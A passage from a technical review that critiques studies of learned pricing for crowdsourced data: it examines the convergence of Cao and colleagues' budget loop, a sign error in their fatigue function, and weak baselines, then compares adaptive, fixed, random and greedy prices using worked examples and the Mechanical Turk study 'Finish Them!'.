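Cao and colleagues report one run of the loop, with 5 to 20 workers per buyer. At the end of the first round, one buyer had a negative target and left. The other three buyers' targets were much lower in the third round than in the first, and stopped changing after about ten rounds. Cao and colleagues say the targets dropped early because the first ones were more than the workers could collect.

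The same overshoot may explain the buyer's exit. A buyer with few workers would have reached its capacity first, and its binary search would then have pushed its measured cost far too high. A single measurement from the round with unrealistic targets is therefore weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the buyer was unsuitable for the task.

With three similar buyers left, the loop settles only if ε is above 2. The run did settle, so with these simulated workers the unit cost must have responded fairly weakly to the targets. Real crowds may be different. With the elasticity of 0.1 that Dube and colleagues estimated, each round would multiply the differences among three buyers by 20.

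There is no proof that the loop converges, and one successful run does not show that it always will. Huang and colleagues argue that their own loop takes at most as many rounds as there are buyers, but they count only the rounds in which a buyer leaves, and costs and targets can keep changing in the other rounds.

### Settling at the wrong budget

Suppose the loop in the quadratic-cost example has settled at a unit cost of 0.2. Everyone's numbers are now consistent, but the buyers and the publisher could still do better.

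Each buyer chose its target as if it could get any amount of data at 0.2 per unit. If the other buyers didn't change their orders, a buyer who accounted for its own effect on the price would order 5.6 units instead of 9.1 and keep 0.97 instead of 0.61.

The publisher makes the same mistake as the buyer who paid what the last unit was worth. Its formula treats the buyers' costs as given, but a larger budget raises them. The loop can therefore settle at the wrong budget, in this example about twice the best one. If the publisher cut its budget from 9.73 to 4.81, it would still get 25.7 units, and its payoff would rise from 26.5 to 28.0. The mistake disappears only if the workers' unit cost doesn't depend on how much data the buyer wants.

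One change could fix this and supply the missing proof. Each buyer could first measure what its workers charge for different amounts of data, which would give it a cost curve instead of a single number. If these curves are convex, the buyers' game is a Tullock contest with convex costs, which has only one equilibrium. *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* proves convergence in such contests, including when contestants move in small discrete steps that need not shrink to zero, or respond to the average of the others' past actions. The publisher could then try several budgets and keep the best one.

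### Workers who get less tired as they work

Cao and colleagues want fatigue to build up slowly, then quickly, and then level off. They use an S-shaped curve for this, with a maximum of 0.1, a midpoint parameter δ of 0.5 and a steepness γ of −10. With these numbers, the fatigue of a worker who has contributed d units works out at

0.1/(1 + e^(10d − 4.5)).

The exponent grows with d, so fatigue falls as the worker contributes more.

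| Data contributed | Fatigue with γ = −10 | Fatigue with γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0989 | 0.0004 |
| 0.25 | 0.0881 | 0.0047 |
| 0.5 | 0.0378 | 0.0378 |
| 0.75 | 0.0047 | 0.0881 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.0989 |

With γ at −10, workers are exhausted before they start and fresh once they have done a full unit. With γ at 10, the curve has the shape that Cao and colleagues describe, so the minus sign may just be a misprint in the paper. If the simulation also used the minus sign, the learned behaviour is that of people who find work easier the more they do.

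In the four-buyer example, a buyer with 20 workers pays each about 0.09, so the fatigue of a worker who hasn't started yet would exceed the pay.

Falling fatigue would also change the outer loop. If more data make each unit cheaper, a buyer with a slightly lower cost gets a bigger target, which lowers its cost again. The differences between buyers would then tend to grow steadily, without oscillating, until the weaker buyers dropped out.

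Reversing the sign corrects the curve's direction, but the curve is almost flat beyond about one unit, so a tired worker could go on collecting data with almost no extra fatigue. In contrast, the fatigue function of Huang and colleagues, with their settings, grows with the amount of data raised to the power 5/3, so each extra unit is more tiring than the last.

### Workers who can't say no

The simulation penalizes workers for sitting out a step, whereas real workers lose nothing by declining. Suppose a step would pay a worker 0.01 and cause fatigue equivalent to a loss of 0.05. A real worker would decline, but if the penalty for declining is 0.1, the simulated worker takes part and loses 0.04. Simulated workers therefore supply more data for any given budget than real workers would, and the buyers' simulated unit costs are too low.

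Huang and colleagues instead require that every worker be at least as well off taking part as staying out. They design a menu of contracts, each pairing an amount of data with a payment, so that the least willing workers just break even and each type of worker prefers the contract meant for it. The simplest fix for Cao and colleagues' system is to set the reward for declining to zero and retrain the workers. This would probably raise unit costs and could push out more buyers.

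Readers can't check by how much from the paper alone, because Cao and colleagues don't state the penalty, the size of the base reward or how close to the target the binary search has to get. They also leave out λ, α and β, although they promise ranges for α and β. The best budget is close to λα when data are cheap, so the missing values largely determine how much the publisher spends.

Publishing the settings would solve most of this. Anyone could also re-estimate α and β by training models on different amounts of data, as Huang and colleagues did with two sets of small images. λ would still have to come from the publisher, because it depends on what a more accurate model is worth to the publisher's business.

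## Adaptive prices against fixed and random prices

Papers on learned prices usually end by testing them against simpler rules. An adaptive price is one the buyer revises as results come in. A fixed price stays the same in every round, and a random price is drawn again each round. Some papers add a greedy price, the price that has earned the buyer the most so far.

Researchers compare these pricing rules by how much the buyer spends, how much data it collects, and its payoff, which most of the papers call utility. The best rule can depend on the measure, as the ten-worker example shows.

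| Price in each round | Units bought | Payments | Buyer's payoff | Workers' pay minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 | 10 | 100 | −42.5 | 50 |
| Random between 0 and 10 | 5 | 33.3 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Random between 0 and 4 | 2 | 5.3 | 18.9 | 2.7 |
| Fixed at 3 | 3 | 9 | 24.3 | 4.5 |

The fixed price of 10 brings in the most data, the random price between 0 and 4 costs the least, and the fixed price of 3 gives the buyer the highest payoff. Lower spending is an advantage only when two rules bring in the same amount of data, since a buyer can always spend less by buying less.

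A buyer gets less data for the same money with random prices than with a steady price. A buyer who draws prices between 0 and 10 spends 33.3 a round on average and gets 5 units. The same money at a steady price of 5.77 buys 5.77 units, or 15 percent more. Payments here rise with the square of the price, so the high-price rounds cost far more than the low-price rounds save.

The workers in this example respond the same way every time, so an adaptive buyer who offers everyone the same price can do no better than paying 3 in every round, which earns 24.3 a round. That is 66.7 more than the fixed price of 10 earns and 18.3 more than a random price between 0 and 10 earns, but only because those are bad prices.

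### A baseline that pays too much

Cao and colleagues tested their three-level market against the first two rules in the table, a fixed unit price of 10 for data and a random unit price between 0 and 10. As they added data buyers, the publisher's budget barely rose, while its payoff and the total amount of data rose substantially. The publisher's payoff was also well above its payoff under either baseline.

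The flat budget follows from the shared-pool formula and would appear even if no prices adapted. Suppose again that λα is 10, β is 1 and every data buyer pays its workers 0.2 per unit. Going from two buyers to ten raises the publisher's best budget only from 9.60 to 9.78. The data rise from 24 units to 44 and the publisher's payoff from 22.6 to 28.3, because more competitors push down the pool's rate per unit.

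The gap in payoff depends heavily on the choice of 10 as the fixed price. In the formulas, a pricing rule affects the publisher only through the data buyers' unit cost, and the publisher's payoff falls whenever that cost rises. Unit costs elsewhere in the paper start at 0.2, one-fiftieth of the fixed price. With four buyers and λα at 1,000, the publisher's payoff would be 7,230 at a unit cost of 0.2 and 3,331 at a unit cost of 10. With λα at 10, the publisher would cancel the task at a price of 10. The only reason Cao and colleagues give for choosing 10 is that the price has to lie in the range their analysis allows.

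The adaptive system is meant to find a unit cost at which the workers deliver the data, so a fair baseline would be the lowest fixed price at which they deliver it.

### Greedy and random buyers

In the phone-sensing simulation of Zhan and colleagues, the PPO buyer earned more than a greedy or random buyer, and the five phone owners earned less from it. Zhan and colleagues attribute this to the greedy and random buyers always setting higher prices. A random buyer does so only if its price range is set high. In the ten-worker example, a buyer who learns to pay 3 leaves workers much worse off than random prices between 0 and 10 would, but better off than random prices between 0 and 4.

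In a study of payments for fresh data, Xu and colleagues found that the buyer and the workers both did better with the learned rate than with random ones. At the highest value of data they tested, one worker's reward was about 15.6 percent higher on average than under random rates. Workers earn more when the rate is higher, so the learned rate was probably above the average random one. The simulated workers followed real Chicago taxi trips, but their costs and decisions came from the model.

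Xu and colleagues also compared the version of their system that knows everyone's parameters with an auction and with a menu of contracts. At the highest limit on total uploads, the platform earned 26.4 percent more than with the auction and 47.3 percent more than with the contracts. They adapted both from methods that solve different problems, so these margins may partly reflect how well the adaptations fit.

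Zhan and colleagues ran a clearer test with their federated-learning system, varying the costs of one of the two participants. They compared the learned payment with those of a random server, which picks a new payment at random each round, and a greedy server, which bases its payment on the best one so far. The learned payment did much better than both at every cost tested.

A greedy rule should do well in this setting, though. When the participants' costs are 1.5 and 4, the best payment is 4.5, and any payment between 3.5 and 5.5 gives the server at least 96 percent of the maximum payoff. A server that tried ten random payments between 0 and 10 would have an 89 percent chance of landing in that range at least once, and could then repeat the best one. The PPO server needed about 4,000 payments to converge. The greedy server's weak result suggests that it tried too few different payments.

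A greedy rule works less well when payoffs vary by chance. Suppose the buyer in the ten-worker example tries prices of 2 and 3 once each, and the payoff at either price has a standard deviation of 4. The price of 2 will look better in over a third of cases, and a greedy buyer may then stay with it. A comparison with noisy workers would therefore be a better test of the value of careful learning than these simulations are.

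Dong and colleagues compared their agent for paying unknown crowds with an earlier learning method by Hu and colleagues and with weaker versions of their own agent. On a set of 7,803 labels from 284 people judging whether Amazon reviews were about books, the new agent quickly reached a positive average payoff, and the earlier method never did. Dong and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds, which is more care than most of these papers report. But they did not test a single flat payment, so the result shows only that their agent beats another learning method.

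In the phone-sensing, federated-learning and fresh-data simulations, the researchers also calculated the best price from the workers' private information, and the learned price came close to it. This is better evidence than the wins over random prices, because it shows that a buyer can find a good price without knowing anybody's costs. But the calculated price is constant in all three simulations, so the agent succeeded by finding a fixed price. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* describes the same aim in the online task-pricing problem, where the buyer tries to learn the best single price over time.

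### When learning pays for itself

A buyer who doesn't know the best price can guess one and keep it, or test several first. In the noisy version of the ten-worker example, a buyer who tests five prices loses about 190 before it can settle on a price of 3. The worse the guess would have been, the sooner the buyer recovers that loss.

| Fixed price the buyer would have guessed | Loss per round compared with 3 | Rounds before learning is the better choice |
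|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.90 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.64 | 116 |
| 5 | 6.27 | 30 |
| 10 | 66.72 | 3 |

Someone who buys data for 50 rounds would therefore do better by guessing a price of 2 than by learning. But a buyer who has to guess can't tell whether its price is closer to 2 or to 10. Learning protects against a very bad price, and a buyer with experience of similar tasks needs that protection less.

Adaptive buyers can also beat the best single price by learning a separate price for each worker. The gain is about 1 percent in the earlier example where half the workers have better-paid work elsewhere, and over 50 percent in the one with hobbyists and professionals. Because this gain comes from offering workers different prices, the right baseline is the best set of fixed individual prices.

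### When the crowd changes

The strongest reason to keep adjusting a price is that the best price may change. Suppose the ten workers supply half as much at every price, perhaps because a rival buyer has arrived. The best price is then 4, as in the earlier example where the workers' costs were twice what the buyer thought, and a buyer who stays at 3 loses about 5 percent of its payoff.

| Supply at each price | Best price | Payoff at the best price | Payoff at a price of 3 | Loss from staying at 3 |
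|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.21 | 30.8 | 28.7 | 7% |
| Stays the same | 3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 0 |
| Halves | 4 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 5% |
| Falls to a tenth | 7.04 | 7.8 | 5.4 | 31% |

Keeping the old price after even a fairly large change in supply costs the buyer little here, because its payoff is flat around the best price. If searching for the new price cost another 190, a buyer whose supply had halved would need over 200 rounds to earn it back. If the buyer assumes that supply is still proportional to price, it can avoid the search and calculate the new price of 4 from the amount it bought at a price of 3.

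Adapting to temporary changes in supply is even less worthwhile. Suppose supply alternates each round between normal and half of normal. A buyer who always knows which kind of round is coming can switch between prices of 3 and 4 and earn 21.3 on average, compared with 21.0 for a buyer who always pays 3.34. That is a gain of only 1.4 percent, and no learning agent would time the changes perfectly.

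These numbers depend on the smooth curves in the example. A fixed price would be much riskier if supply collapsed altogether below some price, or if the buyer had a deadline.

### Repricing every hour on Mechanical Turk

*Finish Them!* (2014) comes closest to a field test of adaptive prices. The researchers had 14 hours to get Mechanical Turk workers to check 5,000 pairs of photographs of athletes and say whether both photographs in a pair showed the same person. They paid two cents for every job and varied the price per pair by putting 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 pairs into a job.

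The researchers first ran each job size once as a fixed price. The jobs with 20 pairs cost $5 in total and finished in eight hours. They then used the results to estimate how readily workers accepted each size, and wrote a program that chose a new size every hour based on the work and time remaining. Over five runs on different days, this scheme cost $3.20 on average and finished within six hours. Accuracy was around 90 percent under both schemes.

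The 36 percent saving probably overstates the benefit of changing the price. The 20-pair jobs finished six hours before the deadline, so a slightly lower fixed price might have been enough to meet it. The researchers did not try 25-pair jobs, which would have cost $4. They also ran each fixed price only once, so an unusually busy or quiet day could have affected the comparison.

Job size may matter as well as price. The repriced version was both cheaper and faster, which is odd because lower pay should slow the work down. In the fixed-price trials, work went faster with jobs of 50 pairs than with jobs of 30 or 40, although the larger jobs paid less per pair. The researchers suggest that large jobs keep people working, since Mechanical Turk pays nothing until a worker completes the whole job. The hourly program mostly chose 20 or 50 pairs, so it benefited from this effect too.

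The comparison also leaves out the cost of the information the program used. The 10-pair and 20-pair trials together cost $15, more than eight times what one repriced run saved. The buyer got labels for that money, but a company that needed only one set of 5,000 would have bought the second set only for the information.

### Deadlines and budgets

*Finish Them!* also explains why repricing helps with a deadline. In a simulation based on Mechanical Turk activity from January 2014, a buyer had to get 200 tasks done in 24 hours with 99.9 percent certainty. A fixed price had to be 16 cents, while a price that changed every 20 minutes averaged between 12 and 12.5 cents. A buyer who can reprice starts lower and raises the price only if the work falls behind, instead of always paying a price high enough for an unlucky day.

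The saving was smaller with more tasks or less time. Repricing also protected the buyer from wrong estimates of how readily workers would accept tasks. When the researchers gave both methods a wrong estimate, the repricing program raised its pay and left almost no tasks undone, whereas the fixed-price method often missed the deadline. Both methods did badly on 1 January, when activity was unusual all day.

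By contrast, *Finish Them!* proves that a buyer who has a fixed budget and wants the work done as fast as possible on average gains nothing by changing prices along the way. Suppose a share F(p) of arriving workers accept a price p. The buyer then waits for 1/F(p) workers on average to get one task done. The total average wait is the sum of these numbers over all the tasks, which doesn't depend on the order of the prices, so the buyer can choose all the prices at the start.

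The buyer needs at most two prices, apart from a small rounding error. With 200 tasks and a budget of $25, the simulated buyer can offer 100 tasks at 13 cents and 100 at 12 cents, and workers will take the better-paid ones first. The work took 23.2 hours on average but could take from 18 to 30, which is too wide a spread for a buyer with a 24-hour deadline. The proof assumes that the buyer already knows what share of workers accept each price.

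### What changing prices do to workers

In the standard model, workers do better when prices vary because they can work more when the price is high. If the buyer in the ten-worker example alternates between 2 and 4, the workers earn an average of 5.0 per round above their costs, compared with 4.5 at a steady price of 3. The buyer's payoff falls from 24.3 to 22.5.

Real workers seem to dislike pay cuts more than they like raises. In the transcription experiment of Doerrenberg and colleagues, a cut drove away about twice as many workers as a raise of the same size kept. A buyer who tests prices above and below the current one could therefore lose more workers when it cuts the price than it keeps when it raises it. The simulated workers in the phone-sensing study don't behave this way, so its comparison leaves out a disadvantage that only adaptive and random prices have.

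The order in which a buyer tries prices may also matter. *Adaptive Contract Design for Crowdsourcing Markets* cites 2013 work by Yin and co-authors on an anchoring effect, in which the first price a worker sees for a task influences how costly the task seems. If so, a buyer who starts at 5 and moves down to 3 may get fewer units at 3 than one who starts at 1 and moves up. A learning agent would record both results as the supply at a price of 3, so its estimate would depend on the order in which it tried the prices.

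The Mechanical Turk test did not fully expose workers to this problem, because every job paid two cents and only the number of photographs changed. Many workers in the low-paid jobs also left after one or two, so they had little chance to notice a change. An expert who works for the same buyer for months would surely notice.

Dong and colleagues also mention the risk that workers share information and compare their pay. They leave fairness to future work, although their agent gives every worker a separate payment. A buyer could limit the damage by testing new prices only on people who have not yet worked for it and keeping its promises to the others. This slows learning and works only if enough new people keep arriving.

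### What a fair comparison would need

The first comparison to add is with the best fixed price. In a simulation, researchers can calculate this price because they know every worker's costs. With real workers, they would have to estimate it by testing several prices, as the Mechanical Turk researchers did with their five job sizes, preferably with smaller steps between prices near the best one.

The next baseline to include is a simple bandit algorithm such as UCB, which is much easier to run than PPO and suits workers who respond only to the current price. None of the five learning systems compared here was tested against one. The tests of BP-UCB, a bandit algorithm for buyers with a budget, were stronger because they included the best fixed price and took workers' costs from a Mechanical Turk survey, though the survey's offer was hypothetical.

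Researchers should also count the buyer's payoff from the first round onward. Many of the learning curves show that an agent ends up near the best price, but the buyer's total payoff also depends on the rounds before that. Over 50 rounds, the five-price test in the ten-worker example averages a payoff of 20.5 a round, less than a fixed price of 2 would have earned. Over 1,000 rounds it averages 24.1, and the payoff lost while learning hardly matters.

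Smaller differences in payoff take more rounds to detect. A single round would be enough to distinguish a payoff of −42.5 from one of 24.3. With the same standard deviation of 4, a buyer would need about 170 rounds under each price to detect the 5 percent loss from staying at 3 after supply has halved, and roughly 1,500 to detect the 1.4 percent gain from perfectly timed price changes. Five days of good results on Mechanical Turk can therefore be evidence of a large saving but not of a small one.

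Finally, real workers should face the different pricing rules at the same time, as workers faced different rates of pay in the experiments that Dube and colleagues reanalysed. The parcel company could split its workers at random into three groups and pay one the best price from an earlier trial, another the price a bandit algorithm picks, and the third the price a PPO agent picks. It would then compare labels, payments and payoff from the first day. Each group would have to be large enough to supply a useful number of labels at every price, and the test could fail if workers discussed their different rates on a forum.
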